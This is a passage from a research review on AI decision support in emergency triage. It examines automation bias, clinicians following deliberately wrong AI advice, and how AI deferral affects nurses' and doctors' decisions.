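The volunteers in *Learning to Trust* saw about 25 wrong answers in nine minutes. Serious triage errors are much rarer. Suppose a system has a fault that makes it choose the wrong level for 1 patient in 200, perhaps older women whose heart attacks cause nausea but no chest pain. The probability that a nurse meets at least one such case among n patients is

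1 − 0.995ⁿ

The chance of meeting at least one case passes 50% at 139 patients and 95% at 598. But one case looks like bad luck. The nurse would need to see about 1,260 patients to have a 95% chance of meeting at least three cases, which is about the fewest that might suggest a pattern.

The Fribourg department treats about 42,000 patients a year and had 42 triage nurses eligible for the study. If they shared the work equally, each would triage about 1,000 patients a year.

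| What the nurse sees | Patients needed | Time if every outcome is known | Time if one outcome in ten is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case, 50% chance | 139 | 7 weeks | 1.4 years |
| One case, 95% chance | 598 | 7 months | 6 years |
| Three cases, 95% chance | 1,260 | 15 months | 12.6 years |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the nurse recognises each error, remembers it, and sees what the patients had in common. The system may also be wrong for only some of the patients in the affected group. Suppose 1 patient in 200 belongs to a group for whom the system is right 60% of the time, instead of its usual 85%. The nurse would need to know the results for about 20 of these patients to have a 75% chance of detecting the difference while keeping the risk of a false alarm below 5%. That would take around 4,000 patients, or four years of triage with perfect feedback, and the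 supplier might well have updated the model by then.

A whole department learns much faster than one nurse. At 42,000 patients a year, it would see 1,260 patients in 11 days and 4,000 in about five weeks. It therefore makes little sense to rely on individual nurses to discover the AI's rare faults through use. Somebody has to collect the outcomes centrally, look for patterns, and tell the nurses what they find.

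Common features of a system are easier to learn from experience. If the system defers on one patient in ten, a Fribourg nurse would see about 100 deferrals a year. If 20 of those patients turned out to be urgent, the nurse could estimate the share of deferred patients who are urgent to within about eight percentage points, which is enough to learn that a deferral does not mean "nothing to worry about". This also requires the nurse to find out the patients' outcomes. None of the three laboratory papers tested an AI that could withhold its answer.

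### Whether better feedback would help

Some studies have given clinicians feedback on their own diagnoses rather than on an AI's. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, 125 Dutch interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, some with feedback and others without, and then all diagnosed another ten without feedback. Confidence accounted for 5% of the variation in accuracy for interns who had received no feedback, 12% for those who had learned whether they were right, and 19% for those who had also received an explanation. This matters for reliance because a nurse has to judge their own accuracy as well as the system's. It is unclear whether the interns became better judges of their own ability or just better at reading X-rays. The test also followed immediately, so the effect may not have lasted.

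*Improving the Accuracy of ED Triage Using the Australasian Triage Scale* reports that the share of patients in the correct category rose from 73.8% to 90.6% after an audit, staff education and changes to the system. Because the project combined these measures, the effect of feedback alone is unknown. The project measured whether nurses had applied the scale correctly, not what happened to the patients. A senior nurse can do this kind of check the same day, but it cannot reveal a patient whom the scale itself ranks too low.

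Strauss and colleagues built a tool that lists each emergency doctor's recent patients who died in hospital, needed a higher level of care within 24 hours of leaving the department, or came back within 72 hours. Twelve doctors tried it and found the information much easier to get. The study tested the tool's usability and did not measure whether it improved their decisions. For triage, such a list would also need to show what the AI had recommended and what the nurse had chosen. Otherwise the nurse would learn that a patient had died but not whether the AI had flagged the danger.

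One project, Yang and Malliaris's *Trust Calibration and Patient Decision in AI-Supported Infectious Disease Triage* (2026), addresses feedback and AI triage together. It describes an experiment in which people accept or reject an AI's triage recommendations in realistic scenarios, while the AI's accuracy and the clarity of the feedback vary. The abstract gives no results. It calls the people only "participants", and "Patient Decision" in the title suggests that they may not be nurses. The paper is part of the conference's Emergent Research Forum, which the call for papers, AIS's *AMCIS 2026* (2026), lists separately from full papers.

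## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong AI advice

Unlike students and online volunteers, who have little knowledge with which to judge an AI's answer, clinicians have years of training. Researchers have tested how much that training protects them by showing them wrong advice, usually planted deliberately, and counting how often they follow it.

### What the older reviews found

Most research on automation bias in medicine before 2025 studied programs simpler than today's AI, such as those that interpret heart tracings or check prescriptions. In their 2012 review, Goddard and colleagues proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician first reaches the right answer, then changes to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate in that older work ranged from 6 to 11%, and cites a pooled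 estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. If that increase is relative, a clinician who would get 20 of 100 cases wrong alone would get about 25 wrong if the advice were wrong in all 100.

*Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a false computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and patients then received unnecessary drugs in 10%.

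A clinician with a negative consultation rate of 6 to 11% may still be following the AI every time. Nurse A, in the earlier example, always took the AI's answer and so changed 60 right decisions to wrong ones among 1,000 patients. The rate was only 6% because this error can happen only when the nurse is right at first and the AI is wrong, which was not the case for most patients.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system among the usual causes of automation bias. The evidence for some of these is weaker than the list suggests. Outside medicine, some researchers found that people relied on automation more when time was short, and others found that they relied on it less. Researchers also used to associate automation bias with multitasking, but later found it in single tasks where the advice was hard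 to check. Some triage advice is hard to check too. A nurse can retake a patient's blood pressure in a minute, but cannot check a prediction that the patient will need intensive care tonight.

### Ten correct suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

In the best-known recent experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from a purported AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps determine what happens to the patient next. The system suggested the correct category for all of the first ten mammograms and a wrong one for 12 of the next 40.

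| Readers | Number | Rated correctly when the advice was right | Rated correctly when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers (over 15 years on average) misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's advice was wrong, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

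The table compares wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice, so the gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers overstates the harm from wrong advice. If, for example, they would have rated 65% correctly without advice, then correct advice raised that figure by 15 points and wrong advice lowered it by 45.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning (Sánchez, 2026), describes the opening run as a way to build the system's credibility. It was reasonable for readers to come to trust the system during that run. An AI that is right 70% of the time, as this one was on the remaining 40 mammograms, would get ten in a row right less than 3% of the time. Under the updating rule that Biswas and colleagues used, a reader who initially estimated the system's accuracy at 70%, and gave that estimate the weight of ten cases, should have raised it to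 85% after the run. The run was unrepresentative, but readers had no way to know this.

All 27 radiologists saw the opening run, so it is unknown how much of their later reliance it caused. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an adviser's perfect record made students more likely to follow its wrong advice only if they had received feedback. A radiologist can partly make up for the lack of feedback by comparing the AI's suggestion with their own reading, and ten matches in a row probably feel like strong evidence that the AI is reliable. A hospital could easily create the same conditions by accident, such as by introducing a triage tool in a quiet month when most patients are straightforward.

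### Comparisons with unaided readings

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI marks. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. This last result shows that readers can resist false alarms, but the groups were too small to show that experts generally do.

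False alarms correspond to over-triage, but false reassurance is the more dangerous error at triage. In an eye-tracking study of mammography, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag a cancer, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Many of them had apparently barely looked at the evidence, rather than weighing it and siding with the AI. A triage nurse who sees "level 4" might similarly skip the question that would have revealed the danger.

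### Physicians who had studied AI's weaknesses

The Lahore trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them, chosen at random, saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. They made the errors subtle but intended trained doctors to be able to spot them, according to the trial registration on MedPath.

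Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the most likely diagnosis, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

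These averages cover all six cases, although only three included flawed advice. If performance on the other three was unaffected, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that included it. Participants didn't have to use ChatGPT, and about 70% in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial shows that flawed AI advice still had a large effect on physicians who had completed 20 hours of training. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. It also had no group without AI, so physicians given half-flawed advice may still have done as well as they would have alone.

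### Nurses and physicians judging wounds

Few experiments of this kind include nurses. Kücking, Busch and colleagues tested 223 physicians and nurses in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (2026). The participants made 1,338 decisions about whether photographs showed maceration, where moisture has softened the skin at the edge of a wound. They judged photographs first without AI, then with AI recommendations, some of which were wrong.

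The odds of a correct decision were ten times higher when the recommendation was correct than when it was wrong. The difference in the percentage of correct decisions is smaller than tenfold. For example, a group that was right 60% of the time with wrong advice would be right 94% of the time with correct advice. Overall, the AI made no clear difference to accuracy, since its benefits and harms roughly cancelled out.

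*Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of what appears to be the same experiment, covers 210 participants, 133 of them nurses. Each participant saw six recommendations, three of them wrong, and nobody had told them that the system could make mistakes. They agreed with the wrong recommendations about 39% of the time, counting each "not sure" answer as half an agreement. The rate was 29.1% among participants with a certificate in wound care and 45.8% among those without one.

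Nurses agreed with wrong advice 39.4% of the time and physicians 37.5%, but the gap grew to about nine percentage points after the researchers adjusted for wound training and other differences. The most likely explanation is that more of the nurses had the wound training certificate, which offset whatever advantage the physicians had. For triage, this suggests paying more attention to training in the specific task than to job title.

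Like other agreement rates, the 39% includes people who would have misjudged the wound without any help. In the 2024 analysis, participants who thought the system more beneficial agreed with its errors more often, but in the 2026 analysis, trust in AI had no significant effect on accuracy. Asking nurses how much they trust a tool would therefore be a poor way to identify the ones it is likely to mislead.

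### Time pressure and anchoring

Triage nurses rarely have as much time as these participants did. Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of a time limit on 28 pathology specialists, 25 of them pathologists, who estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each specialist judged 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The AI's estimates, including the wrong ones, came from a working model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

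The researchers counted an estimate of the percentage of tumour cells in a sample as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one kind of genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells.

| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct answers that became wrong after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
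| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The AI improved the average estimate but not the decisions at the cut-off. Pathologists corrected 29 wrong answers after correct advice, but changed 38 right answers to wrong ones after wrong advice (about 7% of all 560 assessments). Some of those 38 changes may have had little to do with the AI, because a pathologist who estimates 26% one day could easily estimate 24% two weeks later. Nobody repeated the task without AI to measure how often that happens.

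Time pressure did not make these reversals more common. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that it made them more severe, since the average error rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points. But each average comes from 19 cases with widely varying errors, so the difference could be due to chance.

There is better evidence that specialists relied on the AI more under time pressure. The researchers modelled each final estimate as a mixture of the specialist's earlier estimate and the AI's. In this model, a 20-point increase in the AI's estimate raised the final estimate by about 8 points without a time limit and by nearly 10 with one. A separate measure of reliance, a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 without a time limit to 0.54 with one, a statistically significant increase.

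Rosbach and colleagues describe this shift towards the AI's figure as anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a piece of information one has already seen. But moving partway towards a second opinion is often sensible, and they cite an argument that moving about halfway is rational when the adviser is independent and well intentioned. The shift looks like a bias here because the specialists also moved towards the AI's poor estimates. They moved less towards these than towards the good ones, so they could tell the two apart to some degree.

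The time limit had only a small effect, which is reassuring for triage, but the experiment used a countdown, and Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that real time pressure comes from the number of cases waiting. Triage nurses are also interrupted, and a nurse who returns to a half-finished assessment may see the AI's triage level before forming an opinion.

### When the AI shows its evidence

Clinicians might catch more errors if they could see how the AI reached its answer. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared physicians' opinions of "agentic" AI, which can search guidelines, use calculators and examine parts of an image as it works, with their opinions of AI that cannot. The agentic system was OpenAI's o3 with its tools visible. The comparisons were o3 without tools and the older GPT-4o, which answered without showing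 any reasoning. Both models are now several generations old.

In one case, a 24-year-old woman came to an emergency department with a racing heart and badly controlled asthma. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. With tools, it looked up whether adenosine was safe in asthma, found a guideline, visible to the physician, that warned against it, and changed its recommendation to verapamil.

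Three physicians assessed the systems on 315 such cases, drawn from examinations and textbooks, and ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues counted an answer as trusted if it was ranked first.

| | Agentic AI | Same model without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that physicians trusted (over-reliance) | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Correct answers that physicians did not trust | 4.6% | 52.9% |

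When evidence was visible, physicians rejected correct answers far less often but accepted wrong ones almost as often (23.9% versus 27.4%, a difference small enough to be chance). Because the agentic system was right in only 34.9% of cases, 49 of the 154 answers that physicians ranked first were wrong.

The method exaggerates the contrast in the second row because physicians could rank only one answer first in each case. If both versions of the model were right and the physician preferred the agentic one, the other counted as a rejected correct answer. The first row has a similar problem, because physicians had to rank one answer first even when all three were wrong, and they might never have acted on it. The physicians also made no decisions about patients and did not record their own diagnoses, so the rates describe preferences among answers and only loosely resemble reliance.

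Physicians favoured the agentic system's reasoning in 84% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. In 15 of the 50 cases where they rejected its reasoning, the system had misapplied a real source. A nurse with two minutes can quickly see that a recommendation has a citation, but checking that the citation fits the patient takes much longer.

### How far experience protects

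In almost all of these experiments, people who knew the task better were harder to mislead. In another experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted radiography images before and after seeing an AI's opinion, and the AI's errors hurt students' performance more than that of the average participant.

| Experiment | Effect of wrong advice | Less expertise | More expertise |
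|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Mammograms still rated correctly | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | Fall in scans called unremarkable | 40 points | 0 points |
| Kücking and colleagues | Wrong recommendations accepted | 45.8% | 29.1% |
| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* | Fall in accuracy | 9.6 points (students) | 4.8 points (all participants) |

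The pathologists' reliance on the AI also fell with experience, by 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1 for each step up through four bands, from under five years to over fifteen. Pathologists who had been confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt confident after seeing its estimate had relied on it more. A nurse who feels certain after seeing the AI's triage level may therefore have got that certainty from the AI.

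Skill at the particular task seems to protect people from wrong advice more than length of experience does. In the wound experiment, people who had the certificate or did well on the unaided photographs accepted wrong advice less often, while age made no difference. In the 2026 analysis, however, longer work experience was associated with better accuracy. If skill does protect people, triage nurses may be least protected where wrong advice would do the most harm, since the Swiss nurses in the study by Jordi and colleagues did worst on the sickest patients.

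That protection may also weaken over time. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. The study compared two periods and had no control group, so other changes could explain the fall.

### The benefits of correct advice

Experiments that focus on wrong advice provide little evidence about whether clinicians are better off with AI. In the radiography study, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those effects were the same at any error rate, the AI would improve overall accuracy as long as it was right more than 26% of the time. For students, the threshold would be about 42%. But if losing a correct decision did ten times as much harm as gaining one did good, the AI would have to be right more than 78% of the time,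 rather than 26%, to do more good than harm.

Large trials with real patients also found benefits. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported mammogram reading raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, AI raised the share found to have a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Sánchez counts both trials among the strongest evidence in the field, and rates the evidence of harm from automation bias as weaker because it comes from single or limited studies. Clinicians can also rely on AI too little. In a trial of diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

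Some evidence from live care suggests that doctors do not simply copy an AI's advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help, and found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. But the chatbot's advice was not deliberately wrong, and notes that are similar on average could still contain a few serious errors.

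The high rates of planted errors are another reason for caution. They ranged from 30% in the main set of mammograms to 50% in the Lahore and wound experiments. If Dratsch and colleagues' inexperienced readers had reacted in the same way to an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, they would have rated 77% of mammograms correctly overall, not 62%. But they might have reacted differently. Kücking and colleagues cite research from outside healthcare in which people who had used a highly reliable system for a long time trusted it more and performed worse. Each error may therefore be harder to catch when errors are rare, although rare errors do less damage in total.

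### Wrong urgency levels at the triage desk

None of these experiments gave triage nurses wrong urgency levels. Tajima, whose simulation of nurses' reliance used data from online workers, calls testing with real nurses an essential next step. The existing results leave a wide range of possibilities. Suppose a system gives the wrong level to 50 of every 1,000 patients. Nurses would agree with about 15 of those levels if they behaved like the certified wound-care staff, and about 23 if they behaved like the uncertified staff. If they did as badly as the inexperienced radiologists, about 40 of the 50 patients would be given a wrong level. Some of those patients would have been given a wrong level even without the AI.

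The mammography task is perhaps the closest to triage in form, because BI-RADS is also an ordered scale that affects what happens next. But a radiologist has only the images, while a triage nurse can see the patient, ask questions and notice if the patient gets worse. This could make wrong advice easier to reject, but it could equally make it harder when the patient looks well, like the 71-year-old woman whose heart attack caused only nausea and exhaustion.

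The direction of the error probably matters. A nurse may readily accept advice to move a patient up, because a mistake would take up a bed, but resist advice to move one down, because the nurse would be held responsible for a mistake. A crowded waiting room could reverse that preference, since moving patients down reduces the immediate demand for beds. An experiment could test both effects by showing nurses the same patients with advice that is one level too urgent and one level not urgent enough, on quiet and busy simulated shifts.

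## Experiments in which the AI withholds its advice

In the wound, mammogram and pathology experiments, clinicians made errors when they could see the AI's answer. Hiding answers that are likely to be wrong should help, provided clinicians then decide as they would without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*. The 11-point rise in misses in the earlier worked example comes from their experiment.

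### "The model defers to you"

The participants cared for hospital patients in nine American states. About 71% were senior doctors, and most of the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each worked through nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. Each case gave a real patient's history, examination, blood tests and chest X-ray, slightly altered for privacy. The usual causes of acute respiratory failure are pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (a chronic lung disease), and a patient can have more than one. Clinicians rated how likely each cause was, then decided whether to give the treatment for it, which was antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

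All the clinicians did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see a model's scores for all three causes and 134 to see a version that hid unreliable scores. This version replaced each hidden score with the message "the model defers to you" and still showed the scores for the other causes. The model made 135 predictions, three for each of 45 patients, and got 75% of them right. The researchers chose 28 of these predictions to hide in the second version, and about nine in ten of those were wrong.

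Clinicians in the deferral group first had to pass a check on what a deferral meant. The required answer was that the tool might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition, and that clinicians should make their own assessment.

The results below are for those 28 predictions.

| | No AI | Prediction shown (mostly wrong) | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
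| Unnecessary treatments (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False-positive diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all the extra unnecessary treatment that came with wrong advice, but none of the extra missed treatment. Clinicians missed 31% of needed treatments when working alone and 42% when the model deferred, a statistically significant rise. Jabbour and colleagues had preregistered diagnosis as their main outcome, and the rise in missed diagnoses was not statistically significant. They compared each AI version only with unaided work, so they did not test whether 55% correct treatment was reliably better than 50%.

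Signal detection theory suggests that diagnosis and treatment changed in different ways when the AI deferred. A "hit" here is a condition that was present and that the clinician recognised, or treated. For diagnosis, d′ changed little (0.86 without AI, 0.91 with a deferral), while c rose from 0.15 to 0.35. Clinicians could tell who had the disease about as well as before, but wanted more evidence before diagnosing it. For treatment, d′ fell from 0.75 to 0.43 and c rose only from −0.12 to 0.01, so clinicians had mainly become worse at telling who needed treatment. These figures are rough because the averages behind them have wide margins of error.

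Deferral did not make clinicians less willing to use the remaining advice. Both groups saw the other 107 predictions, 91% of which were right. Treatment accuracy on these cases was 76% without AI, 81% for the group that saw every prediction and 83% for the group with deferrals. Weighting the deferred and non-deferred cases by number gives an overall accuracy of about 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with deferral.

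It is less clear whether deferral led to more missed treatments overall. Where the model showed its prediction, misses fell from 15% without AI to 11% in the deferral group, but this drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, deferral reduces total misses as long as the conditions on which the model defers account for less than about 27% of the treatments patients need.

### Why clinicians might miss more

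Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a deferral as a negative finding. These clinicians may have assumed that the model would have given a score if it had detected signs of heart failure. Everybody had passed the check, but people can pick the right definition from a list and still react differently when interpreting a patient's X-ray. The diagnosis figures fit this explanation well, since clinicians missed more disease and made fewer false-positive diagnoses than they had without AI. The treatment figures fit it less well, because unnecessary treatment only returned to its usual level.

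Another possibility is availability bias, the tendency to think something likely because it comes easily to mind. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia, a low one for COPD and none for heart failure has been reminded of pneumonia, and may stop looking for other causes once pneumonia seems to explain the breathlessness.

The researchers also wondered whether a deferral made cases seem harder and pushed clinicians into slower, more analytic thinking, which some research links to diagnostic error. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average difficulty rating was 1.17 without AI and 1.27 with deferral. This small difference is weak support for that explanation, and the experiment could not distinguish between the three possible explanations.

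If triage nurses are reassured when the system defers, the harm would come at the ESI's question about high-risk situations. Suppose the system defers on the 71-year-old woman who has a heart attack but no chest pain. If this makes a nurse slightly less inclined to suspect her heart, the nurse would place her in level 3 instead of level 2. In the five-category national system described earlier, that would allow a wait 50 minutes longer.

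Availability bias would matter for software that displays several risks at once. If the screen shows the woman's 12% risk of serious infection and 2% risk of stroke but withholds her risk of a heart attack, the nurse may check her temperature again and not think of an ECG. This problem should not arise with a system that recommends only a triage level, because when it defers, it shows nothing else that could draw the nurse's attention.

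### Clinicians who had used decision support before

Missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, but only from 35% to 37% among those who had. This may be because clinicians learn what a deferral means by using such tools.

There is little evidence for that. Only 37 of the 134 clinicians in the deferral group had used such tools, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference for significance. The experienced users were also older (median age 38 against 34), more often men (59% against 38%) and more often doctors (83% against 69%). Profession alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because missed treatments rose by 11 points among doctors and 10 among physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Age or some unrecorded difference might explain it.

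The contrast also comes partly from different starting points, because the experienced users missed more treatments than the others when working alone. For diagnosis the contrast mostly disappears, with misses rising 5 points among experienced users and 8 among the others. Nothing suggests that the tools these clinicians had used before deferred.

### How firm the result is

The researchers knew the true diagnoses and chose by hand which predictions to hide. Only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right, whereas Bondi and colleagues' wildlife model would have been right on more than half of the images it deferred. A system in real use would hide correct advice much more often, so clinicians would probably gain less from its deferrals than they did in this experiment.

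The order of the cases is a more serious problem. The unaided cases always came first, so anything that changes over a 20-minute survey, such as tiredness or impatience, looks like an effect of the AI. Missed treatments rose by 10 points in one group and 11 in the other, whether the screen showed a mostly wrong prediction or a deferral. We would expect roughly this pattern if the deferral message didn't cause the rise. Tiredness doesn't easily explain why the same clinicians did better on the visible predictions, although good advice could have offset it. A third group that did all nine cases without AI would have helped separate the AI's effect from that of the case order.

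The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to the two AI versions, so the difference in unnecessary treatment between the versions (55% against 41%) is easier to attribute to deferral than the rise in misses is.

In an appendix, Jabbour and colleagues report that a fault in the survey showed some participants the same case twice. They also excluded 13 responses from people who finished unusually fast at an odd hour and never replied when asked to verify their medical training. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the main result.

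The experiment differed from triage in several ways. Its clinicians used laboratory results and X-rays to choose treatments for people already in hospital. They had no waiting room to manage and could not re-examine the patients. On a real ward, a colleague might have corrected a mistake the next morning. A triage nurse who misinterprets a deferral has less information for correcting the mistake, though the nurse can look at the patient.

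### Four messages about the same images

Bondi and colleagues had earlier found that telling people about a deferral made them more accurate. They asked 198 online volunteers whether there was an animal in each of 80 wildlife photographs. An AI model had deferred on every photograph, but the volunteers did not know that it had deferred on all of them. Each photograph came with no message, a notice that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both.

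| Volunteers' accuracy | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% | about 59% |

The figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the published averages. The notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points, and adding the prediction removed most of that gain. The researchers had selected the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. When volunteers saw the prediction without the notice, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on photographs the model had right and fell by 8.7 points on those it had wrong. Volunteers already tended to agree with the model where it was right, so a correct prediction could change few of their answers.

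Bondi and colleagues suspected that the notice led people to expect a difficult photograph and look more closely, but they did not record how long anyone looked. Jabbour and colleagues proposed almost the opposite, that clinicians who found a case harder might make more mistakes.

The two experiments may conflict less than they seem. The wildlife figures measure overall accuracy, which can stay the same while false alarms fall and misses rise. The hospital clinicians' overall diagnostic accuracy also barely changed. The wildlife volunteers saw the four messages in mixed order, which avoids the problem of unaided cases always coming first. However, their photographs with no message were not quite unaided work, because other photographs in the same session had messages. The wildlife task also had only one model prediction to withhold, so no other prediction stayed on the screen to draw attention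 away.

Two wildlife specialists who took the same survey were also more accurate when told that the AI had deferred, but the messages affected them somewhat differently than they did the volunteers. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the pattern to hold for every kind of data, use or level of expertise.

### Deferring with reasons

A system can also give the clinician information about the case when it defers, which *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) calls guided deferral. The paper's language model reads spinal MRI reports and decides whether each of several conditions is present. When it is unsure, it passes the case to a person, along with the main reason for the diagnosis, the main reason against it, a conclusion and a probability. In the paper's example, the report describes a narrowing that presses on a nerve but never names the condition in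 question. The model gives the narrowing as the reason for the diagnosis, the missing name as the reason against it, and a probability of 60%.

A triage version for the 71-year-old woman might read: "For level 2: sudden nausea and exhaustion at 71, and a beta-blocker may be hiding a fast pulse. For level 3: normal vital signs, no chest pain. Probability of level 2: 45%." A clinician is unlikely to mistake this for reassurance, but it is still a prediction, and Bondi and colleagues found that showing predictions on deferred cases did more harm than good.

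Strong and colleagues piloted their guidance with 20 biomedical researchers, none of them spinal specialists, on the model's 30 least certain predictions. Participants answered first, and only those who disagreed with the model on a report saw the guidance and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average their final answers were more accurate than the model's. The guidance helped both when the model was right and when it was wrong, so participants were not simply following the model.

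One likely reason for the better result is that participants could check the guidance against a short report in front of them. A nurse could check a statement like "she takes a beta-blocker" almost as quickly, but a claim about how such patients usually fare would take longer to check.

The pilot does not show how much the reasons themselves contributed. Strong and colleagues did not compare them with a plain deferral or with a note saying only that the model disagreed, and a second look at the report may have been enough to correct some mistakes. Participants received no guidance when they made the same error as the model. A triage desk using this procedure would also need time to collect the nurse's own answer first. Fluent reasons could be persuasive even when they are wrong, as the advisers' arguments were in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

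### Effects on the advice that still appears

When a triage system defers on some patients, the deferrals may change how a nurse treats its recommendations for the others. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 online participants, who made eight decisions about personal finance. For each decision, participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice, but they never learned which answers were right. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two of the middle four decisions, and the screen read "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to it.

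Participants who rated their own financial skill highly switched answers 38% of the time if the AI had always advised and 53% if it had sometimes withheld advice. For everyone else, the figures were 73% and 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. The confident participants who always got advice seem to have tired of it. On questions they had first answered wrongly, their acceptance of the advice fell from 57% to 41% during the session, while acceptance held steady in the group whose AI sometimes withheld advice.

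Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing recommendations against one's own opinion. The confident participants did report less effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice, but the researchers estimate that reduced effort accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

Triage nurses may resemble the confident participants, since most of the Swiss nurses in the study by Jordi and colleagues were confident. If so, occasional deferrals might make them more willing to accept good advice. But every recommendation in the finance experiment was sound, so accepting more of them could only help. A triage model that defers when its confidence is low will still make some mistakes with high confidence, and more receptive nurses might accept more of those too.

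The AI withheld advice at random, so some of the advice it withheld was good. Over the middle four decisions, 83% of final answers were good in the group with deferrals, compared with 91% in the group that always received advice. A triage system that defers too readily would also reduce the share of good decisions.

Participants read in the instructions that the AI would advise only when its input was highly valuable, and that any recommendation reflected high confidence. Before the first deferral, confident participants in the two groups accepted advice at similar rates. This suggests that the instructions alone did not cause the difference, but the comparison is based on few answers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a system that defers without explanation.

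### When most deferred cases have the same answer

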